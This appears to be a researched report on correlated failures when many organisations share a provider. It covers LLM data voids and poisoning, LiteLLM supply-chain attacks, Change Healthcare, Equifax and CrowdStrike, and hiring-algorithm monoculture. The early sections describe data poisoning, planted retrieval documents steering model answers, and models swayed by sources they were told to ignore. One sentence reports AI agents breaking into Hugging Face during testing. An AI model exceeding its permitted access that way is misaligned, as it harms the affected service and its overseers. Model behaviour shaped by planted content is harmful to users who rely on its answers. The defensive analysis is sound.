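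The highest rates of repetition come from questions chosen because reliable coverage was missing. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such questions. About 70% of each model's answers on contested or false claims repeated the claim, often with a warning or attribution. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of its answers and Mistral in about 34%.

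Each audit used different questions and scoring, so these percentages cannot be read as a trend. They still suggest that the shortage of reliable pages is a large part of the problem, whether or not anybody planned to exploit that shortage.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, aims to damage models rather than to spread a political message. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* attributes it to a group of industry insiders, citing an anonymous employee of a major US technology company. The organisers ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to poisoned pages. AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026) reports that these pages contain code that looks correct but has subtle errors, and that the target is one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026.

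At about four characters per token, a terabyte is roughly 250 billion tokens, nearly as much text as the largest model in the 250-document experiment was trained on. The campaign hopes to serve a terabyte, but much of it may never enter a training set. Developers routinely remove duplicates, so a site that gives every crawler the same saved poisoned page adds very little. They can also run code to check that it works before training on it.

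Poison Fountain's organisers claim that small amounts of poisoned data can seriously damage a model, and The Register reports that the 250-document result inspired them. That result doesn't support the claim, because it concerned a rare trigger rather than a model's general quality. No one appears to have published a measurement of Poison Fountain's effect on any model.

*Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a similar tool, which feeds nonsense to crawlers and is meant to make mass collection too expensive. It might succeed without degrading a model at all, if developers had to spend enough on cleaning their data.

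### Several providers, one source of error

AI assistants from competing providers draw on the same public web, even if the providers share no staff, models or computers. If a bank buys tools from two vendors for safety, both tools may still retrieve the same false page. Monitoring for intruders would not detect this, because neither vendor's systems have been breached.

The audits are only weak evidence of how often this produces correlated failure. Six of ten chatbots repeated the Truth Social story, perhaps because of a shared fault, but some agreement would happen by chance. If each chatbot independently failed on a third of prompts, six or more would fail together on about 8% of them, or three or four of NewsGuard's 45 prompts. Alyukov and colleagues provide slightly better evidence, because several chatbots in their re-test supported false claims in response to the same prompts. They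 consider it unlikely that different chatbots would have invented the same error.

The data-void problem may be worse for decision tools than for news. A major war has thousands of reliable articles about it, but a small company applying for a loan may have almost none. A rival could fill the gap with a few pages accusing the company of fraud, and every lender whose software ran the same web search for reports about the company could find the accusation. *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, a blog post about an experiment on retrieval tools, reports that a handful of planted texts among millions could steer answers to chosen questions. In that experiment the attacker could add documents directly to the collection, which is easier than getting a page to the top of a public search.

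The audits above tested chatbots' answers rather than loans or job applications, so they can't show how often planted pages would change a decision.

Providers can stop some of these errors quickly. After NPR sent Microsoft the queries that had failed, those queries stopped producing AI summaries. But a provider has to learn of a false page before it can act, and the owner of a small company may never find out why a lender refused the loan.

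### Ranking sources, restricting them and checking for agreement

The simplest defence is to rank sources by reliability and tell the model to trust the better ones, but models don't always follow such instructions. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one, which still influenced 9% to 43% of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are older models, but it seems safer to remove an unreliable source before the model reads it.

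Blocking known propaganda sites is only a partial defence. The Pravda network keeps adding new sites, and its stories also appear elsewhere. When Global Disinformation Index blocked 191 sites, those sites appeared in the search results for only 1 of 34 answers, down from 30. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 and 13, and the sample was too small to show any effect. *SWARM* (2026) found that a blocklist tested on 2,183 search results missed 251 pages that supported propaganda narratives. Of those pages, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international organisation or fact-checking sites.

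An allow-list is stricter, as the tool may read only sources that somebody has approved. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims and gives this approach some support. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* claims that the company's data "completely eliminated" false claims from a set of answers, but NewsGuard also ran the test.

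Allow-lists work well for a hospital tool that needs only published guidelines and a few journals. They work less well for a lender, because the approved sources may never have mentioned the applicant. An approved site can also be wrong, as the *SWARM* figures suggest, and if hundreds of deployers buy the same list, one bad entry can mislead all of them.

Corroboration means requiring several sources to agree before the tool relies on a claim. If a false claim has a 10% chance of appearing in each of three independent sources, all three will carry it 0.1% of the time, but this rises to 10% if two of them copy the third. The Pravda network copies material in this way, and Miller reports that models cited the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material through 437 different links.

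A tool should therefore count how many independent origins a claim has, not how many pages repeat it. AI assistants can sometimes do this. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Claude whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude said that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the Russian defence ministry, and that it could not find independent confirmation. A lending tool could likewise report that an accusation of fraud has a single origin, and leave it out of the score until a person has checked it.

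## Attacks on Change Healthcare in 2024 and LiteLLM in 2026

An attacker who breaks into a provider can do far more than one who plants false pages on the web. In 2024, criminals copied the records of most Americans from Change Healthcare, a company that handles medical claims and payments, and shut down its service. In 2026, attackers twice put credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a software library that many organisations use to connect to AI models. Neither company reported any sign that the attackers changed a score or a recommendation, but the Change Healthcare attack delayed a great many decisions.

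### Decisions that ran through Change Healthcare

Change Healthcare belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which also owns the largest US health insurer. Change Healthcare mainly runs a clearinghouse, which passes claims from hospitals, doctors and pharmacies to insurers and returns the insurers' responses. According to SC Media, it processes 15 billion transactions a year, affecting one in three US patients.

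Many of these transactions are part of a decision. Before a pharmacist fills a prescription, software checks whether the insurer will cover the drug and how much the patient owes. Other software screens claims for errors before they reach the insurer. Besides carrying transactions, Change Healthcare wrote and supplied InterQual, a set of medical-necessity criteria that hospitals and insurers use to judge whether a patient needs a particular treatment or a hospital bed.

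### Nine days from entry to shutdown

On 12 February 2024, criminals used stolen login details to enter a Change Healthcare portal for remote access to desktops, as UnitedHealth's chief executive, Andrew Witty (2024), told Congress. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. ArcaMax reports that UnitedHealth required this protection throughout the company, but the company had not enforced the rule on this portal.

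The intruders moved through the network and copied data, according to testimony quoted by TechTarget. On 21 February, a gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat encrypted the company's systems, making them unusable, as UnitedHealth Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes. UnitedHealth did not yet know how the gang had got in, so it cut all connections to Change Healthcare's data centres, Siddiqui (2024) reports. This was a reasonable way to protect everyone connected to the data centres, but it would also have cut deployers off from any systems that still worked.

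UnitedHealth paid a ransom, reportedly $22 million, but recovery was slow. According to a critical statement in the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) on 1 May, Change Healthcare had not fully restored its services after more than two months. The company listed its clearinghouse as restored only in November, about nine months after the attack.

UnitedHealth's latest count of the people affected is 192.7 million, more than half the US population, according to HIPAA Journal. The US health department (HHS, 2024) warned that the disruption directly threatened "critically needed patient care". The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) called it the most consequential cyberattack in US healthcare history. In its March 2024 survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care, including delays in authorising necessary treatment. Hospitals that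 were harmed may have been more likely to respond, but even if this bias were large, a majority would still have been affected.

Those delays are the clearest effect on decisions, and for a patient who cannot wait, a delayed approval can have the same effect as a refusal. The public accounts describe encryption and theft but do not mention altered claims checks or medical-necessity criteria. That omission is weaker evidence than a finding that the rules were intact, because an altered rule would probably go unnoticed unless somebody looked for it.

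### How the March 2026 attack reached LiteLLM's users

LiteLLM lets a program send requests to AI models from many companies in a single format. An organisation can build it into its own software or run it as a gateway, a server that holds the organisation's keys for each AI company and forwards every request. A vendor of CV-ranking software might use LiteLLM without its customers knowing. The security company Socket estimates that people and automated systems download it about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

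The March attack began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the hijacking of Trivy to 19 March. Five days later, LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded and ran Trivy without specifying a version. The hijacked scanner stole the token (a password used by software) that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the registry where most Python programmers get libraries.

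The attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. They did not change the public source code, so a customer who read it would not have found the malware. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, while installing version 1.82.8 was enough to trigger it.

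According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, keys for logging in to servers, and other secrets stored on the computer. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's notice says this lasted about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because its own staff imposed the quarantine. It also fits better with the number of downloads, which PyPI puts at more than 119,000. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, there would have been only 68,000 downloads of all versions combined in 40 minutes.

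At the usual rate, LiteLLM would have been installed about 258,000 times over the full 152 minutes, so roughly 46% of installations fetched a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installations were unpinned, meaning that they took the newest version. The number of victims is probably far below the 119,000 malicious downloads, since an automated build system can download the same library many times a day.

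Hudson Rock, a cybercrime intelligence company, later analysed a 153-gigabyte archive stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, Help Net Security reports. That count is a better guide to how many organisations were exposed, though the theft of a credential does not prove that anybody used it. The security company Wiz reported that LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments, according to *LITELLM BACKDOOR*, a personal web page about the attack. That figure measures how widely organisations used LiteLLM, and would greatly overstate the number that installed a malicious version.

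### The October attack got past the new defences

LiteLLM rebuilt its release system after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists separate environments for testing and scanning, short-lived credentials for publishing, and digital signatures that let users verify the source of a container image (a ready-to-run software package). Seven months later, the new system built, signed and published malware.

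*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when somebody at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental internal tool. The team noticed quickly and marked the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service where the company keeps its code. The tool needed a token only to propose changes to code, but this one gave full control of every project.

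The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. Any engineer could now start a release and any other could approve it, so the attacker used one stolen identity for each step. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. Keeping the rule would probably have forced a more conspicuous attack, which someone might have noticed sooner.

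The malicious version was available on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes on 21 October, and as a container image for about 50 minutes longer. Wiz put the PyPI downloads at about 49,000, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026). The malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. It also tried to copy the AI companies' keys from gateway databases. About four and a half hours after the release, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon cloud credentials gave access to. This suggests that the attacker wanted to run models at the victims' expense.

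On Linux and Mac computers, the October malware checked every hour for new code to download and run, but researchers saw only test values before GitHub removed the file that directed it, according to a bulletin from the consultancy Ankura (2026). With that access, an attacker could have changed the answers that a model returned to a lender or a hospital. According to the same bulletin, nobody has established a link between this malware and the group behind the March attack.

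| | Change Healthcare, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | Stolen login details | Hijacked security scanner | Published key that nobody cancelled |
| Theft of data | Personal data of 192.7 million people | Credentials linked to 2,488 corporate domains | Credentials; number of victims unclear |
| Loss of service | Months | None reported | None reported |
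| Altered decisions | None reported, but many delays | None reported | None reported, but the malware could run new code |

### Separating networks and build systems

Network separation divides computers into compartments, so someone who enters one cannot freely reach the others. At Change Healthcare, a barrier between the remote-access portal and the systems that held patients' records might have prevented most of the theft. It might also have shortened the outage, because UnitedHealth could have disconnected one compartment and kept the rest running. To do that, UnitedHealth would have needed to know which compartments the intruders had reached, and it did not know this on 21 February.

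The same principle applies to building software. According to *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), all the steps of LiteLLM's build process shared one environment in March, so the scanner could read the publishing credentials. The scanner did not need them, and if it had run in a separate environment, the hijacked version would have had no publishing token to steal.

LiteLLM made this separation after March, but the owner's account had authority over every compartment. Separation therefore works only if no single login, including those of the people who set it up, can control every compartment.

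### Credentials that do less and expire sooner

Multi-factor authentication would probably have stopped the Change Healthcare intruders at the portal, because they would have needed more than a password. It would not have helped LiteLLM in October, because GitHub issued the stolen tokens to people who had already proved their identity, and so required no further proof from whoever held them.

A provider can reduce the harm from stolen tokens by limiting what each one can do and how long it works. The experimental tool's token could have been restricted to proposing changes to a few projects. An intruder could still have suggested malicious code, but a person would have had to accept it. Cancelling the master key in May would have been even simpler. The attacker did not use it until 136 days after LiteLLM published it.

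Short-lived credentials would have helped somewhat in March, since they prevent an attacker from storing a token and using it weeks later. But a malicious program running inside the release process can still use a token in the minutes before it expires, so expiry must be combined with separation.

### Fixed and verified versions

A deployer can pin a library, which means naming the exact version it wants. A lock file also records a hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. If anybody alters a file, its fingerprint changes and the installer rejects the file. Deployers with lock files made before 24 March were safe from that day's attack unless they updated. LiteLLM's official container image was also unaffected because it used pinned versions.

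However, attackers can attach a version label to malicious code. In October, the malicious container image appeared under the labels "latest" and "main-stable", so a deployer that asked for the stable version received malware. The hijackers of Trivy had likewise moved existing version labels to malicious code. Identifying a version by its hash avoids this problem, because nobody can attach the same hash to different contents.

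PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore anything published within a set period, such as the last three days. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have blocked them all. A cooldown works only if someone else finds the malware during the wait. In March, the first report came 79 minutes after the upload, and 13 users eventually reported the packages. If every user had waited three days, PyPI would have had to rely on researchers who examine new packages without using them in their own work.

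The cooldown also delays security fixes. In its security posts, LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can study a published fix and exploit the flaw before users have upgraded. PyPI therefore advises deployers to let urgent security updates skip the cooldown, but an attacker could try to disguise malware as an urgent update.

Signatures did not protect deployers in October, because a signature only identifies who published a file, and LiteLLM's own system had published this container image. However, the build records gave the code's source as "Berri-AI/litellm", with a hyphen that the real project's name, "BerriAI/litellm", does not have. Deployers whose software compared the recorded source with the expected one would have rejected the image.

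Deployers need to verify model files too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, where many deployers download models. A deployer that had recorded a model's hash before the break-in could check whether anyone had altered its copy since.

### Working without the provider

A manual fallback lets staff carry on without the provider by telephoning insurers, submitting paper claims or applying written criteria themselves. It could have reduced the delays after the attack on Change Healthcare, but it could not have prevented the data theft.

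A manual fallback could not have replaced the whole service. Fifteen billion transactions a year is about 41 million a day, so if a clerk could handle 100 a day, the country would need 410,000 clerks. A realistic fallback has to put urgent cases first and relax the rules for the rest. For example, an insurer could agree in advance to cover urgent treatment without prior approval during an outage, and to accept late claims. This would need few extra staff, but the insurer would have to pay for some treatment it would otherwise have refused.

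Some deployers could use a second clearinghouse instead. This works best if they have already signed the contract and tested the connection, because thousands of others will be trying to switch in the same week.

Many organisations install LiteLLM so that they can switch between AI companies when one has an outage. TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* recommends using a gateway of this kind, but notes that the gateway can also be the source of a breach. A deployer can guard against this by keeping a tested direct connection to at least one AI company. LiteLLM's developers benefited from a similar choice in May 2026, when attackers poisoned a library published by the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM sends its requests to Mistral directly and had never installed that library.

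### Would small deployers have done better alone?

The March attack suggests that hospitals and software companies would not be safer if they ran everything themselves. Customers whose gateways LiteLLM hosted were unaffected, while many that installed the library themselves had not pinned a version. LiteLLM also fixed a login flaw for all its hosted customers before announcing it, whereas everyone else had to notice the announcement and upgrade. Small organisations are less likely to have someone who does this promptly.

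In October, LiteLLM's official container image, which had been safe in March, carried the malware. Enterprise customers who used LiteLLM's private registry were not affected, so paying for a separate channel gave better protection than using the free public one.

Change Healthcare's missing login protection was a basic error that a small clinic could easily make too. As in the example of the 100 lenders, if harm is proportional to the number of records stolen, sharing a provider reduces harm on average as long as thieves breach the provider less often than they would have breached a typical clinic. Nobody can estimate from one attack how often thieves would breach Change Healthcare in the long run.

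The Change Healthcare outage is harder to defend in this way. If one pharmacy's claims system fails, a patient can often go to another pharmacy, but in this outage the other pharmacy often depended on Change Healthcare too.

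## Faulty updates at Equifax in 2022 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Providers can also fail without being attacked. For about three weeks starting in March 2022, a programming mistake at Equifax, one of the three major US credit bureaus, distorted the credit scores the company sold to lenders. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a computer security company, crashed more than 8 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike's customers could see the failure immediately, but lenders learned about the wrong credit scores only after Equifax had corrected the mistake.

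### A frozen date in Equifax's scoring server

Equifax holds borrowing records for most American adults. To produce a credit score, its software first turns a person's records into attributes, such as whether the person has ever been 60 days late on a credit card payment. A formula, such as one from the company FICO, then calculates the score from these attributes.

Some attributes depend on the current date. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB)'s *Consent Order* (2025), which Equifax accepted without admitting or denying the findings, describes a code change on 17 March 2022 that made some scoring models use a fixed date instead. The CFPB calls the new code "test code" that Equifax had put into a live system. Some lenders buy the attributes and calculate their own scores, so the error could reach those scores too.

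The CFPB does not give the fixed date, but if it was a year old, a payment missed in March 2020 would have looked one year old instead of two, which could have lowered the score of somebody who had since paid on time. A payment missed the month before the error might not have counted at all, which could have raised somebody else's score.

The CFPB reports that Equifax itself found that more than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. In its first public statement, Equifax (2022) had said that fewer than 300,000 people's scores moved by 25 points or more, without giving the direction. If both counts are right, up to about 160,000 people could have had scores at least 25 points too high. Lenders would bear the cost if those borrowers failed to repay.

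Most scores were correct. Fannie Mae (2022), which buys mortgages from lenders, told them that the error might have affected about 12% of scores based on Equifax data in that period. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* cites an unnamed source's breakdown for mortgages, in which under 1% of scores moved by more than 20 points. The CFPB concluded that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms.

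Equifax discovered the mistake itself in March 2022, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2024). The company's statements that August do not explain what alerted it, though knowing this would help other providers decide what to monitor. Equifax originally said it had fixed the fault on 6 April, but its latest statement, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026), gives 8 April, the same date as the CFPB. If Equifax did discover the mistake in March, it continued to send out wrong scores for at least a week afterwards.

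### Why a single lender could hardly notice

A lender received a score for each applicant but no corrected version to compare it with, so a 690 that should have been 705 looked normal. The fault also left credit reports unchanged (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *What Equifax’s credit score errors mean for consumers*, 2022), so a lender or consumer who checked the report would have found nothing wrong.

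Any fall in applicants' average score was too small for a lender to notice. According to a letter to Equifax from the Office of Senator Warren, 18% of applicants at one big bank had wrong scores, which were off by an average of 8 points. Even if all those errors were downward, the average across all applicants would have fallen by only 0.18 × 8, or about 1.4 points.

If applicants' scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, the average for 1,000 applicants typically differs from its long-run level by about 3 points by chance. On the same assumption, a lender would have needed more than 40,000 applicants in those three weeks for the fall in its average score to be three times the usual chance variation. A very large bank might have had that many, but a new advertising campaign or a change in interest rates could also easily move the average by a point or two.

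Sharing a provider made the error easier to correct, because one repair fixed new scores for every lender. Equifax (2022) said in a second statement that it had sent lenders updated scores for the affected weeks.

### Late warnings and later penalties

Fannie Mae notified lenders on 1 June, almost eight weeks after the fix, and Equifax made a public statement on 2 August. By then, lenders had approved, priced or refused the loans. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that gave customers the terms they should have received, and dozens did so, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. That remedy depended on each lender choosing to reopen old decisions.

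The CFPB's order included a $15 million penalty, which also covered years of failures in Equifax's handling of consumers' complaints about their records. Equifax paid New York $725,000 in a separate settlement over the scoring error, which it estimated had lowered the scores of about 76,000 people in the state. Pennsylvania, where the error lowered the scores of an estimated 51,000 people, received a $470,000 penalty plus costs, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*.

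Equifax is now likely to pay much more. On 17 August 2026, a judge gave preliminary approval to a $100 million settlement for about 4 million people whose scores or attributes had changed, according to Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). Equifax denies breaking the law. If everyone claimed, each person would get about $25 before lawyers' fees and other costs are deducted. The fewer people claim, the more each claimant will get. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, according to *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026) by Gibbs Mura, one of the law firms that brought the case.

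### How one rule crashed 8 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that monitors activity on a computer and blocks apparent attacks. CrowdStrike delivers changes to the sensor itself, including its AI models, in full software releases. It delivers detection rules for new attack techniques faster, in data files that the sensor can read without any change to its code. The faulty 2024 update was one of these data files.

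CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to February 2024, when a new version of the sensor introduced a type of rule for detecting misuse of the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The rule type's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

For five months the mismatch did no harm, because every rule of this type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to read the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two new rules, one of which required the sensor to read that value.

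Several checks had failed to expose the problem. CrowdStrike's validator compared the new rules with the definition, which wrongly specified 21 inputs, so the check relied on the same mistake as the rules. The 12 automated test cases for the rule type all had a wildcard in the last field. CrowdStrike also stress-tested the rule type, but with a test rule that accepted any value. It did not run each later rule through the part of the sensor that would interpret it. Earlier rules of the same type had worked, but they all had a wildcard in the last field.

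When Windows next reported activity of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, and the code contained no check to stop it from reading past the end. In an ordinary program, this kind of fault usually closes only that program. But part of the Falcon sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where the same fault crashes the whole computer.

CrowdStrike's update crashed over 8.5 million machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). Many could not restart normally because the sensor's kernel component loads early in start-up to catch malware that does the same. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* describes machines caught in loops of crashing and restarting. A computer in such a loop cannot reliably download a corrected file, so technicians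 had to repair many machines one at a time.

CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors were online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages cover all Windows sensors, including any that never crashed, so they make the recovery look faster than it was for the affected machines. If half the sensors had crashed, 97% overall would mean that 94% of the crashed ones were online. The 99% figure is close to full recovery, since the number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week.

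### Preventing a crash can hide a fault

CrowdStrike's report, published 18 days after the outage, lists changes the company had made or scheduled. CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21 and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Automated tests now try a specific value in every field, and the company tests every new rule before release. It also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

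The added check is clearly an improvement, but it could let a failure go unnoticed. A sensor that ignores a broken rule keeps the computer running, possibly without protection against the attack the rule was meant to detect. The sensor therefore needs to report that the rule failed.

Designers of decision tools face the same choice. If a scoring server can't calculate an attribute, it can return an error or substitute a default value. An error alerts the provider and sends the lender to its fallback. A default value keeps applications moving, but the lender may not know that the score is partly a guess. An error is usually better for a loan decision that can wait a day, but for software that decides whether a patient in intensive care needs attention, a default value with a clear warning may be safer than no answer.

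### Releasing an update in stages

According to its report, CrowdStrike now also releases each new rule to successively larger groups. Between groups, it gathers data on crashes, false alarms and performance, and withdraws the rule if it finds a problem.

Suppose a provider has 10,000 deployers and releases an update to 1% of them on the first day, 10% on the second and all of them on the third. A fault that crashes computers within an hour reaches 100 deployers before the provider stops the release. A silent error that takes 22 days to find, which is how long Equifax's error lasted, reaches all 10,000. To limit that error to 100 deployers, the first stage would have to last more than three weeks.

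A crash that happens only under unusual conditions may also not appear in a small first group. If one deployer in 500 has the settings that trigger it, a random group of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of them. For a group of 1,000, that chance is only 14%, which is why several stages are better than one. The provider can improve these odds by choosing deployers with varied equipment and settings for the first group instead of picking at random.

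With automatic rollback, monitoring software restores the previous version when a measurement such as the crash rate passes a set limit. It works faster than a person, but it must measure something that the fault changes. Equifax's server could have met every target for speed and availability while sending out wrong scores.

Rollback also can't undo everything an update has done. On 19 July, it could have protected computers that had not yet received CrowdStrike's faulty file. Those already caught in the restart loop would have needed a sensor that kept its last working file and returned to it after a failed start. At Equifax, restoring the old code would have corrected the next applicant's score but would not have reversed a lender's earlier refusal of a loan.

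According to the CFPB, a second Equifax error from March 2022 duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the clean-up, it found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020.

### Comparing old and new scores

The best defence against a silent error is to run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine the differences before anyone relies on the new version. If an update wrongly changes 12% of scores, the chance that a random sample of 50 applicants includes at least one changed score is 1 − 0.88^50, or about 99.8%. A lender watching its average score would have needed tens of thousands of applicants to notice the same fault, because ordinary variation between people would hide it. Comparing each applicant's old and new scores removes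 that variation.

Equifax made this kind of comparison only after the fault had reached lenders. The *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026) describes a 2022 analysis that compared the faulty scores with simulated corrected ones. The same comparison before 17 March would probably have exposed the frozen date.

It might not have done so if the fixed date had been the day of the test. The old and new scores would then have matched at first and diverged over the following days. A provider should therefore keep the old version running alongside the new one for a while after release and repeat the comparison.

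The differences are harder to interpret when an update is supposed to change the scores. A new credit model might alter most of them, and a person then has to judge which changes are mistakes, perhaps starting with the largest. The comparison also misses errors that both versions share. Comparing two CrowdStrike rules from before July would not have revealed the missing input, because both would have had the wildcard.

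The CFPB's order requires Equifax to review system changes before release if it can reasonably expect them to materially affect consumers' files or reports. An engineer who wrongly thinks a change is harmless might therefore skip the review. The order also requires Equifax to monitor the results of any change to its systems, which gives it a second chance to catch such a mistake.

Some deployers can make their own comparisons. An employer could submit the same 50 invented CVs to its ranking software every week and ask the vendor to explain any change in the results. This is harder with a credit bureau, because the bureau itself holds the records it scores, and they change as people borrow and repay.

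### What it costs to wait

CrowdStrike says its customers can now choose where and when to install new detection rules. A hospital could install them on office computers first and on machines that support patient care later. Lenders that used Equifax's credit scores had no such choice, because Equifax calculated the scores on its own server. A provider that runs the algorithm on its own server could keep the old version available for a few weeks and let deployers decide when to switch.

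Delaying an update to security software, however, leaves computers without the newest protection. Suppose that attackers using a new technique break into one in 10,000 unprotected deployers each day. If the provider first tests a detection rule on 100 of its 10,000 deployers for a day, attackers will break into about one of the other 9,900 while they wait. If it releases the rule to everybody at once, all 9,900 will be exposed to any fault that the test would have caught.

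If an outage does as much harm as a break-in, waiting a day is worthwhile when more than one update in 10,000 contains such a fault. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as an outage, the threshold rises to one in 1,000. Shortening the first stage to an hour would cut extra break-ins by a factor of 24 and still catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers as soon as the new rule ran.

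Changes to a credit score are seldom as urgent, so a provider usually has time for days or weeks of comparison. The exception is an update that corrects wrong scores, because lenders keep using those scores while the provider tests the correction.

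## One vendor's screening of job applicants at 156 employers

A shared algorithm can turn the same person away from many employers even when it works as its provider intended. Until recently, outsiders could not measure how often this happens, because each employer sees only its own applicants and hiring software companies rarely share their data. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential business information from the paper but could not veto its findings.

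The researchers found that people who applied to several positions failed the screening for all of them more often than they would have if the decisions for each position had been independent. They also found racial disparities that the company's own audits had missed.

### From games to a recommendation

Applicants play 12 or 16 short games, which pymetrics designed to measure traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. In one game, players pop balloons. The software turns each person's play into a long list of numbers, called features. A feature might record how quickly the person reacts or how much risk they take after a loss.

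For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model scores each applicant between 0 and 1, with higher scores for applicants whose play more closely resembles the employees'. A score above 0.5 means "recommend" and a score below it means "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications scored below 0.5.

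The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Anyone who applied to two companies with the same model got an identical score from both, but very few people applied to two such companies. This applies only to companies that shared a model, although Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, describes applicants to any two pymetrics clients as getting "the same score, twice".

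The models usually differed but drew on the same features. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. Someone who played while ill or distracted could therefore be judged on those results in every application pymetrics screened during that period.

### Rejected for every position

Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of the 522 who applied to ten. The 4% figure is much less precise because it represents only about 21 people, and the true rate could plausibly be between 2.5% and 6%.

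Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often people would be rejected from every position they applied to if the rejections were independent. For each person, they multiplied together the rejection rates of the positions that person had applied to. A rougher calculation uses the average rejection rate, 41.8%, for every position. It predicts rejection from all positions for about 3% of people who applied to four (0.418^4) and about one in 6,000 who applied to ten. The researchers' method is more exact, since people who apply often may choose more selective positions. The observed rate exceeded their baseline for every number of applications they examined.

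They then made the same calculation for an experiment that was not restricted to employers using a single vendor. Between 2019 and 2021, the economists Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 applications from fictional people to 108 large US companies and recorded which applicants the companies contacted. The baseline predicted the rate of total rejection well in this experiment.

| | Real applicants screened by pymetrics | Fictional applicants to 108 companies |
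|---|---|---|
| Four applications, all rejected | 10% | 28.9% |
| Expected if independent | about 3% (rough calculation) | 33.3% |
| Ten applications, all rejected | 4% | 3.2% |
| Expected if independent | about 0.02% (rough calculation) | 6.4% |

The fictional applicants failed everywhere more often after four applications because the 108 companies contacted only about a quarter of them. The relevant measure of correlated failure is the gap between the observed and expected rates. The differences in the right-hand column could be due to chance, as only 318 fictional applicants made four applications and 124 made ten.

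### Why sharing may not explain the whole gap

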